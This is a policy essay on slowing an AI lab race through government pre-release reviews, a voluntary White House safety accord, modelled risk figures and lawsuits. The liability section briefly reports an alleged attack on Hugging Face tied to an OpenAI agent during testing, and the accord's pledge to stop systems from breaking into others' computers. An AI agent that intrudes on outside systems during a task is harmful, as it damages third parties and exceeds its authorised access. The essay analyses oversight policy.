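In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order encouraging developers to give the US government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. The period was 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The government kept the framework for these reviews confidential, and in September Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish it. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the reviews hold every lab to the same standard.

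If both labs waited equally long and stopped development during the wait, the speed gap would narrow. Adding four weeks to both cycles in the testing example would cut the careless lab's advantage from 2 times to about 1.3 times. But a lab can use its new model internally while it waits, and the careless lab could finish two or three more versions in 30 days.

The process isn't always voluntary in practice. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Anthropic is the lab with the best safety grade, so the government doesn't necessarily use its power over releases against the least careful lab.

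On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page agreement calls for four layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). The companies also promised to work to stop their systems from breaking into others' computers (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

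The accord covers internal controls and includes xAI, which got an F in the latest safety index, so it could raise standards at the least careful labs if the companies kept to it. But Gan notes that it sets no penalties and no limits on speed. In Gan's model, if every lab raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs also race harder, and the risk falls only from 75% to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk falls to 4%.

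No Chinese developer signed the accord. Axios reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, rejects a pause because he believes China wouldn't pause. A minimum standard that covers only American labs could still narrow the gap among them, but it wouldn't remove this reason to race.

#### Liability

Lawsuits can apply to internal research that no release rule covers. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. If the state wins, other labs will have a financial reason to contain their agents during tests, whether or not they have a framework.

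Damages would have to be large to deter a lab from skipping tests. Suppose skipping 1.5 weeks of testing is worth $150 million to a lab, there is a 5% chance that this causes serious harm to someone else, and half of such cases end in a successful claim. The lab would then expect to lose money only if the average award exceeded $6 billion.

A lab that monitors its agents well and publishes their failures also makes itself easier to sue. If courts and regulators act mainly on incidents that labs disclose, a lab could reduce its legal risk by looking less hard for them.
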